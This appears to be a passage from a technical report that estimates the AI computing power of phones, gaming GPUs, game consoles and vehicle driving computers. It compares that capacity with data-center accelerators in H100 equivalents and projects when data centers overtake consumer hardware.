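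*On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) gives a higher range of 5 to 7 TFLOPS for mobile devices but does not specify the number format. The range probably describes flagship GPUs at 16 bits, since doubling the FP32 ratings of those two Snapdragon chips gives about 5.6 to 7 TFLOPS. Applying that range to all 4.7 billion phones would give at least 23,500 EFLOPS, more than three times the central estimate.

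### The forecast for generative-AI phones

Counting NPUs instead of GPUs gives much larger numbers. In May 2024, Counterpoint Research's *Generative AI Phone Industry Whitepaper* forecast that 1.23 billion "generative AI phones" would be in use by 2027, with a combined AI computing power of over 50,000 EOPS. Counterpoint uses the term for phones that can run large AI models at least partly on the device, for example to produce text or images.

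The forecast implies about 41 TOPS per phone. If these are dense 8-bit operations, 50,000 EOPS equals about 25 million H100e. Counterpoint doesn't specify the format, and the dense 8-bit total would be lower if its data include 4-bit or sparse ratings.

Counterpoint published the forecast with the phone chip maker MediaTek, the phone brands OPPO and vivo, and other partners. The text promotes MediaTek's Dimensity 9300 chip and concludes that the growing computing power of phones confirms the need to run AI partly on them. These companies would benefit if buyers and app developers believed that, so the forecast needs checking against other evidence.

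The implied 41 TOPS is plausible for recent flagship phones. Chen and colleagues list the following peak ratings for three of them.

| Phone chip | GPU, TFLOPS | NPU, 8-bit TOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2.8 | 34 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9300 | 4.0 | 48 |
| Apple A18 | 1.8 | 35 |

Chen and colleagues label the GPU column FP16, but the figures look like FP32 ratings. The A18 figure is close to the 2 TFLOPS per iPhone that Shen and colleagues compare with the H100's FP32 rate.

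NPU ratings also vary by source. *Fast On-device LLM Inference with NPUs* (2024) lists Qualcomm's mobile NPU at up to 73 TOPS in INT8, more than double the figure above. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says that manufacturers measure TOPS under different conditions, so the ratings show only rough classes of capability. It also reports that Apple's NPU has stayed at about 35 TOPS since 2023. Counterpoint had expected the best flagship phones to exceed 60 TOPS by 2025, so Apple's progress was slower than that forecast might suggest.

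### What phone makers have shipped

Sales have kept up with the forecast so far. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025) reports that phone makers had shipped over 500 million generative-AI phones by the third quarter of 2025. At 41 TOPS each, 500 million phones provide 20,500 EOPS, about two fifths of the 2027 forecast.

Counterpoint has changed its forecasts several times. In 2024, it forecast that GenAI smartphones would reach 43% of shipments by 2027. In January 2025, it made what seems a more cautious forecast, expecting the installed base to pass a billion by 2028, according to DT Next's *Installed base of GenAI smartphones to exceed 1 billion globally by 2028*. By October 2025, it expected cumulative shipments to pass a billion by the third quarter of 2026.

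Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) estimates that GenAI smartphones made up 36% of global shipments in 2025 and forecasts 45% for 2026 and 52% for 2027. The 2026 share would be of a smaller market, because Counterpoint expects total phone shipments to fall by 13.9% that year and IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) forecasts a 16.7% drop.

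Based on Counterpoint's figures, cumulative shipments come to about 620 million by the end of 2025 and 1.1 billion by the end of 2026. If total phone sales don't recover in 2027, cumulative shipments would reach nearly 1.7 billion by the end of that year. Even if a quarter of those phones were out of use by then, the installed base would be about 1.25 billion, almost exactly what Counterpoint and MediaTek forecast in 2024.

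The computing power is less certain than the number of phones. Apple and Samsung made over 70% of the generative-AI phones shipped by the third quarter of 2025, mostly expensive models. Counterpoint reports that growth is now shifting to cheaper phones, including some with Qualcomm's mid-range Snapdragon 6 and 7 series chips. These phones probably have slower NPUs. At an average of 35 TOPS, 1.25 billion phones would have about 44,000 EOPS, somewhat less than the forecast.

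### Why the GPU and NPU totals can't be added

The Zhejiang figure of 9,278 EFLOPS covers GPUs and the Counterpoint figure of 50,000 EOPS covers NPUs, often in the same phones. An iPhone 16 counts as about 2 TFLOPS in the first and would count as 35 TOPS in the second. These ratings use different number formats, so adding them would be meaningless.

The two totals also cover different years and groups of phones. Shen and colleagues count all phones sold from 2020 to 2024, including very cheap ones. Counterpoint and MediaTek forecast the total for one class of phone in 2027, when many of the phones Shen and colleagues count will be out of use. Adding the totals would mix past sales with a future installed base and count some phones twice.

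A phone's GPU and NPU ratings can be added if both are converted to 8-bit operations, but the total is only slightly higher than the NPU's rating alone. If the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3's GPU reaches 5.6 TOPS at 8 bits, twice its FP32 rate, it adds 16% to the NPU's 34. In practice, the gain from using both depends on the task. The CPU, GPU and NPU in a phone share the same memory, and Chen and colleagues found that the GPU alone could use 40 to 45 of the available 68 gigabytes per second, while two processors together used only about 60. Memory speed usually limits how fast a language model generates text, so a second processor can increase that speed by about 40% at most, regardless of its TOPS rating.

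Peak ratings are also hard to reach on either circuit. On the same chip, Chen and colleagues got about 1 TFLOPS from the GPU and up to 10 TFLOPS from the NPU, which they ran in 16-bit floating point. The NPU multiplies matrices in blocks of 32 by 32, so it wastes part of its capacity on other sizes. In one test, reversing the order of two matrices changed the NPU's speed sixfold, although the number of operations stayed the same.

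### An 8-bit total for all phones

Counterpoint's "generative-AI phone" label depends on memory and software as well as the NPU, so it excludes many older phones with NPUs that help to process photos. A total for 8-bit computing power across all phones has to include those NPUs.

The roughly 620 million generative-AI phones shipped by the end of 2025 provide 21,700 EOPS at 35 TOPS each. The other 4.1 billion phones probably average only a few TOPS. Apple's 2019 flagship chip has a 5-TOPS NPU, and many cheap phones have a slower one or none at all. If these other phones average 4 TOPS, they would add 16,300 EOPS, for a total of 38,000 EOPS, or 19 million H100e. The total would be about 30,000 EOPS if they average 2 TOPS and about 54,000 EOPS if they average 8.

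Counting NPUs would also raise the 16-bit total, from 7,400 to about 19,000 EFLOPS, if their 16-bit rate is half their 8-bit rate. Manufacturers haven't published 16-bit ratings for the phone NPUs that Chen and colleagues list, so Chen and colleagues assume this ratio. But *Fast On-device LLM Inference with NPUs* reports that 16-bit matrix multiplication on a phone's NPU was up to 159 times slower than 8-bit multiplication on its CPU. Chen and colleagues showed that some NPUs can do fast 16-bit arithmetic, but it would be risky to assume that billions of older ones can. The GPU-based figure is safer, though probably too low for the newest phones.

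Phone makers probably shipped another 240 million generative-AI phones in the first half of 2026, assuming they shipped half of Counterpoint's forecast for the year. If these replaced older phones, the 8-bit total would rise to about 45,000 EOPS, or 23 million H100e. The 16-bit GPU-based total probably grew more slowly, by about a tenth, to 8,100 EFLOPS, or 8.2 million H100e.

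## Game consoles and vehicles

Game consoles and vehicles have much less computing power than phones or gaming cards. At the end of 2025, the consoles in use had a combined peak of about 3,400 EOPS at 8 bits and vehicles had about 3,800, together equal to 3.6 million H100e. The console figure is more reliable because Sony and Nintendo publish their sales and every unit of a given model has the same chip.

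### Consoles sold

Sony had shipped 97.9 million PlayStation 5s by September 30, 2026, according to Gematsu's *PS5 shipments top 97.9 million, Marvel's Wolverine tops 2.4 million* (2026). The total had passed 100 million by November 10, according to Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Business Data & Sales*. Nintendo had sold more than 26.35 million Switch 2s and 157.20 million Switches by September 30, according to Gematsu's *Switch 2 worldwide sales top 26.35 million, Switch tops 157.20 million* (2026).

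Microsoft no longer reports how many Xboxes it sells (Fortune, 2024). Analysts estimate the number by subtracting other makers' sales from the total for all current consoles, which the game publisher Take-Two occasionally mentions. Thurrott's *Microsoft Has Likely Sold Fewer Than 30 Million Xbox Series X|S Consoles* subtracted 65.5 million PlayStation 5s from Take-Two's figure of over 94 million, leaving about 28.5 million Xboxes. But the PlayStation count ended in September 2024 and Take-Two's in November. Thurrott assumed that the two months made little difference, although Sony's table shows 9.5 million PlayStation 5s shipped in the last quarter of that year. If 5 million of those shipped by the end of November, the estimate falls to about 23.5 million Xboxes.

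The same subtraction can also give too low a figure. In a forum thread on the sales-tracking site VGChartz, *Xbox Series sold almost 34.7M by 2.05.2026. LT expectations ?*, one user subtracts Sony's and Nintendo's shipments from a later Take-Two total of about 138 million and gets fewer than 30 million Xboxes. Another replies that Take-Two's total counts consoles sold to consumers, while shipments include those still in shops. Subtracting VGChartz's estimates of consumer sales instead leaves 33 million.

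VGChartz estimates that 34.1 million Xbox Series X/S consoles had been sold by the end of 2025, according to GamingBolt's *Xbox Series X/S Sold More Than 12 Million Units*. TweakTown's *Xbox Series shipment estimates are as high as 35.9 million* gives a range of 25 to 35.9 million shipped by the end of 2024. The calculation below uses 30 million. Using any other figure from 25 to 36 million would change the console total by less than 4%.

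The split between models is also uncertain. The Xbox Series X has three times the computing power of the cheaper Series S, which has no disc drive. eTeknix, citing the market research firm Circana, reported that 66% of the Xbox Series consoles sold in the US in 2025 had no disc drive. Some of those were disc-free versions of the Series X, so the calculation assumes that 60% of all Xboxes are Series S consoles.

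The PlayStation 5 Pro, a faster model from late 2024, made up 3% of all PlayStation 5s sold in the US through 2025, according to *7% of PS5 Owners Have Purchased a PS Portal in the US* (D'Angelo, 2026). The same share worldwide would be 2.8 million consoles. A second estimate, 3.5 million, adds figures for 2024 and 2025. Analysts expected Sony to sell 1.3 million in 2024, according to GameDev Reports' *Ampere Analysis*. Circana put the Pro at 13% of US PlayStation 5 sales in 2025, and 13% of Sony's shipments that year is 2.2 million. The calculation uses 2.8 million for the end of 2025 and 3.5 million for September 2026.

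### What the consoles add up to

Sony and Microsoft publish FP32 ratings for their consoles. Nintendo doesn't, but the number of arithmetic units and their clock speeds imply 0.39 TFLOPS for the Switch and 3.1 TFLOPS for the Switch 2 when they are connected to a television. Both are slower as handhelds, and the Switch 2 runs at a little over half its television rate.

| Sold by September 30, 2026 | Units, millions | FP32 per unit, TFLOPS | FP32, EFLOPS | 16-bit, EFLOPS | 8-bit, EOPS |
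|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 | 94.4 | 10.3 | 970 | 1,940 | 1,940 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 3.5 | 16.7 | 60 | 120 | 1,050 |
| Xbox Series X | 12 | 12.2 | 150 | 290 | 580 |
| Xbox Series S | 18 | 4.0 | 70 | 140 | 290 |
| Switch 2 | 26.4 | 3.1 | 80 | 160 | 650 |
| Switch | 157.2 | 0.39 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 311 | | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,600 |

At 16 bits, the consoles sold equal 2.8 million H100e. In FP32, they would equal 21 million H100s.

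All of these GPUs run at least twice as fast at 16 bits as in FP32. Sony has documented no faster 8-bit mode for the standard PlayStation 5, so the table uses its 16-bit rate for 8-bit work too. Microsoft rates the Series X at 49 TOPS at 8 bits, and the table assumes the same ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed for the Series S. The Switch 2 has an Nvidia GPU from the same generation as the RTX 30 cards, and the table assumes the same speedups at lower precision.

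The PlayStation 5 dominates the total in FP32 and at 16 bits. The original Switch is by far the best-selling machine in the table but supplies only about 4% of the computing power in either format. Fewer than 4% of PlayStation 5s are Pros, but they supply over a fifth of the 8-bit total for all consoles because Sony added circuits, which it rates at 300 TOPS, for neural networks that improve the picture.

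### Consoles in use

Sony reported 49 million monthly active PlayStation 5s in May 2024, according to eXputer's *PlayStation 4 Still Makes Up Half Of Console's MAUs At 49 Million*. Sony had shipped a total of 59.2 million through March, so about 83% of the consoles shipped were active.

Much of the gap had causes other than people giving up their consoles. Sony Interactive Entertainment put sales to consumers at just over 56 million by the end of April 2024, so around 3 million of the missing 10 million were probably in warehouses and shops. Sony's shipment figures also include returned and refurbished units, so they may count some consoles twice. A monthly count also misses consoles that owners use only occasionally or keep offline.

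Unsold stock in shops can be a larger share of sales to retailers for a new console. Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2026) reports 17.37 million Switch 2s sold to retailers by the end of 2025 and about 15 million sold to consumers by late December, 14% fewer. For the original Switch, MMOHuts' *Nintendo says Switch 2 has sold 17.37 million units* gives 129 million players in 2025, compared with 155 million consoles sold. Several players can share one console, so the number of consoles in use is probably below 129 million.

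Many older consoles are no longer in use. The PlayStation 4 had 49 million active units in May 2024, 42% of the 117 million that Sony had shipped since 2013. Carcasole (2025) reports in *Nearly Five Years Into The PS5 Generation, There Are More Players* that the PlayStation 5 had more monthly users than the PlayStation 4 by March 2025. If 40 million PlayStation 4s are still in use, at an average of about 2 TFLOPS each, they would add about 85 EFLOPS in FP32. The table excludes them and older Xboxes.

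The totals below use the PlayStation 5's 83% for every console. That is too high for the original Switch, but halving the Switch's contribution would barely change the totals.

| Consoles in use | FP32, EFLOPS | 16-bit, EFLOPS | 8-bit, EOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,080 | 2,150 | 3,400 |
| Mid-2026 | 1,120 | 2,250 | 3,700 |
| End of September 2026 | 1,150 | 2,300 | 3,800 |

The number of consoles sold exceeds the number in use by about a fifth. The consoles in use in September 2026 have the computing power of 2.3 million H100e at 16 bits and 1.9 million at 8 bits.

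### What a driving computer is

Many cars contain dozens of small processors that control things like the brakes and windows, but these have almost no computing power by AI standards. The computing power is in the driving computer, which runs neural networks on video from the car's cameras to find lanes, vehicles and people, and then steers the car or warns the driver. It has to do this many times a second on limited power. Because the networks are already trained, 8-bit whole numbers are usually precise enough, and they save power. Makers therefore rate these computers in 8-bit TOPS.

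Tesla advertises 144 TOPS for its Hardware 3 computer, introduced in 2019, which is close to the peak calculated from the hardware. Each neural-network unit has a grid of 96 by 96 multipliers, which performs 9,216 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Counting each step as two operations, a unit running at 2 billion cycles a second reaches 36.9 TOPS. Each car has two chips with two units each, for a total of 147 dense TOPS. This peak includes the second chip, even though it is there partly so that the car can keep driving if the first one fails.

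Nvidia rates Orin, the chip in many recent Chinese electric cars, at 254 TOPS. This is probably a sparse rate, because Nvidia's specifications list 275 TOPS as the sparse rate for the version of Orin it sells for robots. The car version's dense rate would then be about 127 TOPS. Nvidia rates the newer Thor chip at 1,000 TOPS at 8 bits and 2,000 at 4 bits, but many carmakers use a 700-TOPS version. Halving that rating to estimate the dense rate gives 350 TOPS.

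The number of chips per car also varies. The Chinese carmaker NIO advertised 1,016 TOPS for cars with four Orin chips, or about 500 TOPS in dense operations. Assuming one chip per car would undercount the computing power of these cars by three quarters.

### A total for vehicles

There seems to be no published total for the computing power in vehicles, so the total below is this report's own calculation. Tesla's deliveries are published figures, but most of the other counts are rough assumptions.

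Tesla has delivered about 8.3 million cars since it introduced Hardware 3. It began replacing that computer with Hardware 4, also called AI4, in 2023. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2024 that all new cars had AI4, according to InsideEVs. By the end of 2025, Tesla had therefore delivered about 4 million cars with each computer. Tesla hasn't published a TOPS rating for AI4, so the central case assumes 360 TOPS, two and a half times Hardware 3's rating. The low and high cases assume 240 and 500 TOPS.

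For Nvidia, the central case assumes 5 million Orin chips and 400,000 Thors, the low case 3 million and 200,000, and the high case 8 million and 800,000. Nvidia's revenue gives a rough upper limit for Orins. The company reported about $5 billion from carmakers in the three fiscal years to January 2026, enough to buy 10 million Orins at an assumed price of $500 each. Some of that money paid for dashboard computers, software and Thors, so the true number of Orins should be well below 10 million.

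The computing power of Chinese suppliers' chips is harder to estimate because it varies so much from chip to chip. Horizon Robotics, the largest independent supplier, had shipped over 10 million chips by the end of 2025, but most were basic models with about 5 TOPS. Its more advanced Journey 5 has 128 TOPS. Huawei's widely used driving computer has about 200 TOPS, and NIO and XPeng now design chips with several hundred or more. The central case assumes 4 million advanced Chinese computers averaging 150 TOPS, the low case 3 million averaging 100, and the high case 5 million averaging 250.

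The last row covers basic driver-assistance chips, which keep a car in its lane or brake in an emergency. Most come from the Israeli company Mobileye, whose chips are in roughly 200 million cars. At an average of 2 TOPS each, these chips provide 400 EOPS, less than the 4 million Teslas with Hardware 3 provide. The low case assumes 150 million chips at 1 TOPS, and the high case assumes 250 million at 3 TOPS.

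| End of 2025, 8-bit EOPS | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Hardware 3 | 580 | 580 | 580 |
| Tesla AI4 | 960 | 1,440 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia Orin and Thor | 450 | 780 | 1,300 |
| Advanced Chinese computers | 300 | 600 | 1,250 |
| Basic driver assistance | 150 | 400 | 750 |
| Total | 2,400 | 3,800 | 5,900 |
| Million H100e | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Tesla accounts for over half of the central estimate of the total, so the missing AI4 rating matters more than any other input. Treating Nvidia's sparse ratings as dense would raise the total by a fifth.

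Under the central assumptions, carmakers added roughly 1,400 EOPS in 2025. If they added half that amount in the first half of 2026, the total would reach about 4,500 EOPS, or 2.3 million H100e. No useful 16-bit total is possible, because the neural-network units in Tesla's Hardware 3 multiply only 8-bit integers.

### Tesla's parked cars

Musk has twice suggested that Tesla could use parked cars for inference (running trained AI models), first on an earnings call on April 23, 2024. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Car Computers Could Be Monetized In Other Ways* (2024) covered the call the next day. Musk compared the idea to Amazon's cloud business and imagined a future fleet of 100 million Teslas, each with about a kilowatt of inference computing. That would total about 100 gigawatts.

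Musk gave the same numbers on the call of October 22, 2025. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that cars that "are bored" could form "a giant distributed inference fleet". In the fuller quotation in EVXL's *Tesla's Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* (2025), he is more tentative, mentioning "tens of millions of cars" first and 100 million "maybe at some point". Musk argued that the cars already have the power supply and cooling that would have to be built for a data center. According to EVXL, the average car is parked about 95% of the time.

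The claim is in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, so it has to be converted to computing power. Tesla put Hardware 3's power use at 72 watts, or 2 TOPS per watt. An H100 delivers about 2.8 TOPS per watt at its full 700 watts. At those efficiencies, 100 gigawatts would provide 200,000 to 280,000 EOPS, or roughly 100 to 140 million H100e. That is three to four times the combined computing power of all AI accelerators sold by mid-2026.

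The existing fleet is much smaller, and none of its cars has computers that draw a kilowatt. If AI4 draws twice as much power as Hardware 3, the 8 million Teslas with either computer would use about 0.9 gigawatts with all of the computers running, under 1% of Musk's figure. Their combined peak performance is about 2,000 EOPS, or about a million H100 equivalents.

The 2025 proposal depends on AI5, Tesla's next car computer, which Musk thought might be more powerful than a car needs for driving. In April 2024, he hoped to have it in cars toward the end of 2025, but no Tesla on the road had one when that year ended. At the 2025 rate of about 1.6 million deliveries a year, Tesla would take about 60 years to sell 100 million cars with AI5.

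PC Gamer's *Elon Musk suggested a novel use for 'bored' Tesla cars* reports that AI5 should be up to 40 times faster than AI4. This is unlikely to describe its peak rate and more likely refers to particular tasks that AI4 handles badly. Even with the low estimate of 240 TOPS for AI4, a 40-fold increase in peak rate would give each car the computing power of almost five H100s, which together draw about 3.4 kilowatts.

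The 100 gigawatts is therefore a projection, based on a fleet that would take Tesla decades to reach at its current sales and a computer that it had not yet put in cars. The figure doesn't belong in an estimate of today's capacity.

### Compared with phones and gaming cards

| | 16-bit, EFLOPS, end of 2025 | 8-bit, EOPS, end of 2025 | 8-bit, EOPS, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs | 7,000 | 25,600 | 31,400 |
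| Phones | 7,400 | 38,000 | 45,000 |
| Consoles | 2,150 | 3,400 | 3,700 |
| Vehicles | | 3,800 | 4,500 |

At the end of 2025, consoles and vehicles together had about 11% as much 8-bit computing power as gaming GPUs and phones. Consoles alone had nearly a third as much computing power as gaming GPUs in FP32 and at 16 bits, but only 13% as much at 8 bits, because most consoles have no matrix units.

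Computing power is probably growing faster in vehicles than in consoles. Carmakers are still replacing basic chips with ones many times more powerful, while Sony shipped fewer PlayStation 5s in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Neither class is large enough to change the consumer total much. The 8-bit estimate for gaming GPUs alone could be wrong by 13,000 EOPS in either direction, which is almost twice the combined total for consoles and vehicles.

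## Whether consumer hardware has become a minor share

At the end of September 2026, consumer devices had about 40% of the two sides' combined computing power at 16 bits and about 60% at 8 bits. They lost their 16-bit majority in spring 2026 and will probably lose their 8-bit majority around the middle of 2027. In early 2023, gaming GPUs alone had several times the computing power of all AI accelerators in either format.

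### Published comparisons

The six publications below discuss how data-center computing power compares with other computing power, but only one gives a number for both consumer devices and data centers.

The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a 2023 newsletter post, leaves out consumer devices because coordinating billions of them would probably be too hard. It compares that year's new H100s with existing supercomputers and public clouds, mainly in FP64, the 64-bit format that many scientific simulations use. At 26 TFLOPS each, 550,000 H100s total 14 EFLOPS. The 500 fastest supercomputers had 5.2 EFLOPS, and the post roughly estimates the public cloud at 25 EFLOPS or less.

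The post then uses the H100's tensor-core rate and concludes that the new chips had eight times the computing power of the existing cloud. That ratio is much too high because the H100 figure of 756 TFLOPS is a sparse rate, while the figure for existing hardware excludes the tensor cores in older GPUs. The post's upper limit for those GPUs corresponds to about a million A100s. At dense TF32 rates for both generations, the new H100s have about 210 EFLOPS, compared with up to 190 for the existing cloud.

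Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) come closer to a full count of the world's computing power in *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*. They multiplied the number of PCs, mobile devices and servers in 2023 by average performance, did the same for mainframes and minicomputers in 1971, and found that the total had grown about 60% a year. They published the growth rate but neither total, and their averages mix floating-point operations with general instructions.

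Azhar and colleagues' forecast of AI computing supply covers only data-center GPUs. It starts from 7×10^28 operations in 2023 and assumes that chips run at half their peak rate. Dividing by the seconds in a year and doubling gives a peak of about 4,400 EOPS, or 2.2 million H100e, compared with 1.6 million in Epoch AI's table for the end of that year. The forecast treats almost every data-center GPU sold in 2022 and 2023 as an A100, for a total of more than 5 million A100s. Epoch AI's table has about a million A100s and A800s, the version of the A100 for China. Many of the other GPUs were probably cheaper, slower cards.

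Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centers* (2025) argues for running more AI on phones, PCs and other devices. The consulting firm forecasts that demand for inference will exceed data-center supply by 18.7 "QFLOPs" in 2030, but it doesn't estimate the devices' total computing power. That is a serious gap because device and chip makers would benefit from the recommendations, and the firm works for businesses as well as governments. The report's main text names no sponsor.

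One QFLOP is 10^30 operations, and the forecast appears to count operations per year. Spread evenly over a year, 18.7 QFLOPs is about 590,000 EFLOPS, or the 8-bit peak of 300 million H100s. The consumer devices counted in the earlier sections totaled about 46 million H100e at 8 bits in mid-2026. Running at peak all year, they could cover about 15% of the gap. Devices will be faster by 2030, but to close the gap, their combined peak would have to grow more than sixfold and they would have to run without idle time.

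*On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* claims that edge devices collectively have computing power "comparable to the cloud". It cites the billions of devices in use and their average of eight idle hours a day, but doesn't calculate total computing power for either the devices or the cloud. The paper's lowest performance figure for a phone is about three times too high for a typical phone. Even at that figure, the world's phones would have only slightly more computing power than all accelerators sold by the end of 2025. If the phones were available for just eight hours a day, their average would fall to about 40% of the accelerators' total.

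Derek Shiller of the research organization Rethink Priorities is more cautious in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which projects how many person-like AI systems the world's chips could run. He writes in a footnote that even if data-center GPUs are "only a fraction of total compute", they may do most of the relevant work because operators can keep them busier. This remark is conditional and gives no number, so it doesn't support a claim that consumer hardware has more total computing power.

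Shiller estimates the computing power of top AI chips in 2025 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP/s, or 13,000 EFLOPS. This covers roughly one year's production and excludes older chips. Epoch AI's data give the same total for 2025, based on sales of about 13 million H100 equivalents and 16-bit performance. The agreement is partly luck, because Shiller started from a rough count of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and doesn't specify the number format of the total.

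Only one publication, a blog post by the economist Brad DeLong, gives numbers for both consumer devices and data centers. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, DeLong (2026) guesses that the world has 10^10 TOPS of computing power in 8-bit equivalents, or 10,000 EOPS. He puts about 400 EOPS of that in supercomputers, heavily used clouds and companies' own servers, and most of the rest in "people's pockets and on their desks", although earlier in the post he writes that the overwhelming share of computing power is not in people's houses.

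Both of DeLong's numbers are far too low. The 400 EOPS equals about 200,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s in just two data centers at the end of 2025. All accelerators sold by then had a combined peak of 39,600 EOPS, four times DeLong's world total. DeLong's consumer figure is also too low, since the generative-AI phones shipped by the end of 2025 had about 21,700 EOPS in their NPUs. DeLong mentions Epoch AI's growth rate for AI chips but doesn't use its chip counts, and presents the world total as a guess.

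### From early 2023 to September 2026

The AI Impacts estimate from April 2023 is the oldest total for consumer hardware that can be compared with Epoch AI's data. Its best guess for all GPUs and TPUs was 3.98×10^21 FLOP/s. The chips Epoch AI lists added up to 0.4 million H100e by the end of March 2023, or about 4×10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is about a tenth of the AI Impacts figure.

This ratio compares a 16-bit figure with one that is almost entirely FP32. In FP32, the accelerators had under 1% of the AI Impacts total. Adding the rough allowance for Nvidia chips sold before 2022 raises the data-center figure to about 0.6 million H100e.

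Gaming GPUs can be compared with data-center accelerators at 16-bit precision. The same older cards that totaled 2,100 EFLOPS in FP32 in early 2023 had roughly 4,500 EFLOPS at 16 bits, while the accelerators had about 640 EFLOPS, including the allowance for earlier chips. Data centers therefore had about an eighth of the combined total, before counting phones, consoles or ordinary PCs.

By the end of 2025, data centers were running the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, or 1.6×10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is four times AI Impacts' estimate of the total computing power of all GPUs in the world less than three years earlier. Consumer hardware had also grown, but much more slowly.

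The next table uses data-center accelerators that are running because the consumer totals cover devices in use. Each consumer share is the consumer figure divided by the sum of the consumer and data-center figures.

| Date | Data centers, million H100e | Consumer devices at 16 bits, million H100e | Consumer share at 16 bits | Consumer devices at 8 bits, million H100e | Consumer share at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
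| End of 2025 | 16 | 19 | 55% | 39 | 71% |
| Mid-2026 | 26 | 21 | 45% | 46 | 64% |
| End of September 2026 | 33 | 23 | 41% | 50 | 60% |

The last row is the least certain. It is based on the assumptions that 33 million H100e, the amount sold by mid-2026, were running three months later, and that consumer devices kept gaining computing power at about the pace of the first half of the year. Counting all accelerators sold by the end of September, about 42 million H100e, would lower the consumer share to 35% at 16 bits and 54% at 8 bits.

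Gaming GPUs alone have a smaller share. Compared with accelerators in operation, their share was 31% at 16-bit precision and 45% at 8-bit precision at the end of 2025. By September 2026, those shares had fallen to about 22% and 34%.

### Totals by device and format

The table below combines the class totals from the earlier sections, in EFLOPS at 16 bits and EOPS at 8 bits. For PCs without gaming GPUs, the low and high cases are half and double the central estimate. For consoles, they are 20% below and 20% above the central estimate.

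| End of 2025 | 16-bit low | 16-bit central | 16-bit high | 8-bit low | 8-bit central | 8-bit high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs | 3,400 | 7,000 | 10,900 | 12,200 | 25,600 | 40,000 |
| Other PCs | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 | 2,800 | 5,500 | 11,000 |
| Phones | 4,900 | 7,400 | 11,300 | 30,000 | 38,000 | 54,000 |
| Consoles | 1,700 | 2,150 | 2,600 | 2,700 | 3,400 | 4,100 |
| Vehicles | | | | 2,400 | 3,800 | 5,900 |
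| All consumer devices | 11,200 | 19,000 | 29,600 | 50,100 | 76,300 | 115,000 |
| Data centers | 11,900 | 15,800 | 21,800 | 23,700 | 31,700 | 43,500 |

The data-center range mostly reflects uncertainty about how many of the chips sold were running. The low case, 12 million H100e, is Epoch AI's estimate if chips start running two quarters after they are sold. The high case, 22 million, counts every chip sold and adds 10% for makers missing from the data.

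The low case is probably too pessimistic. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installing chips took about three months, and by late that year it reported only weeks. But Epoch AI notes that Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for instance when a server maker buys them first. This adds a delay that CoreWeave's figures don't include.

Combining the lowest consumer total with the highest data-center total gives a consumer share of 34% at 16 bits and 54% at 8 bits. The opposite combination gives 71% at 16 bits and 83% at 8 bits. Both combinations are unlikely, because the estimates for every class of device would have to be wrong in the same direction. For gaming GPUs alone, the same combinations give a range of 13% to 48% at 16 bits and 22% to 63% at 8 bits.

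The 8-bit result depends heavily on phones, which make up half of the consumer total. If their dense 8-bit rate were half the central estimate, the consumer share at the end of 2025 would be 64% instead of 71%. The 16-bit result counts phones' GPUs but not their NPUs. If phone and laptop NPUs were included and all ran at half their 8-bit rate, the consumer total would rise from 19,000 to about 31,000 EFLOPS, or two thirds of the combined total.

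Consumer devices have far more FP32 computing power than data-center AI accelerators. Gaming GPUs, other PCs, phones and consoles had about 10,400 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If each of the 16 million H100e in data centers had the H100's FP32 rate of 67 TFLOPS, they would total 1,070 EFLOPS, and the consumer share would be 91%. The true share is probably higher, because Nvidia's B200 counts as 2.53 H100e but is only slightly faster than an H100 in FP32. As explained earlier, FP32 is a poor measure of computing power for AI.

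### When the two sides are equal

If both sides grow at constant rates, the time until they are equal is:

years = ln(consumer total ÷ data-center total) ÷ ln(data-center growth factor ÷ consumer growth factor)

For dates after 2025, the calculation assumes that data-center capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast quarterly additions have grown since 2024. It assumes that consumer capacity grows 35% a year at 8 bits and 20% at 16 bits, both a little below the pace of early 2026.

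In the central 8-bit case, consumer devices had 2.4 times the data-center total at the end of 2025. The data-center total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and the consumer total by a factor of 1.35, so the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of 1.85 each year. At that rate, the two totals would be equal after about 1.4 years, around June 2027.

| Consumer devices counted | Equal at 16 bits | Equal at 8 bits |
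|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs, central case | early 2025 | about September 2025 |
| All devices, low case | spring 2025 | spring 2026 |
| All devices, central case | spring 2026 | mid-2027 |
| All devices, high case | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |

The low case pairs low consumer totals with the high data-center total, and the high case does the reverse. The dates before 2026 are based on Epoch AI's quarterly table for data centers and on consumer totals projected backward at the same growth rates, so they could be off by several months.

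Counting accelerators as soon as they are sold moves the central 16-bit date to about the end of 2025 and the 8-bit date to around the start of 2027. Including NPUs at half their 8-bit rate delays the 16-bit date from spring 2026 to about the start of 2027. In FP32, data centers wouldn't catch up before about 2029, even if new accelerators gained as much in FP32 as they do at 8 bits.

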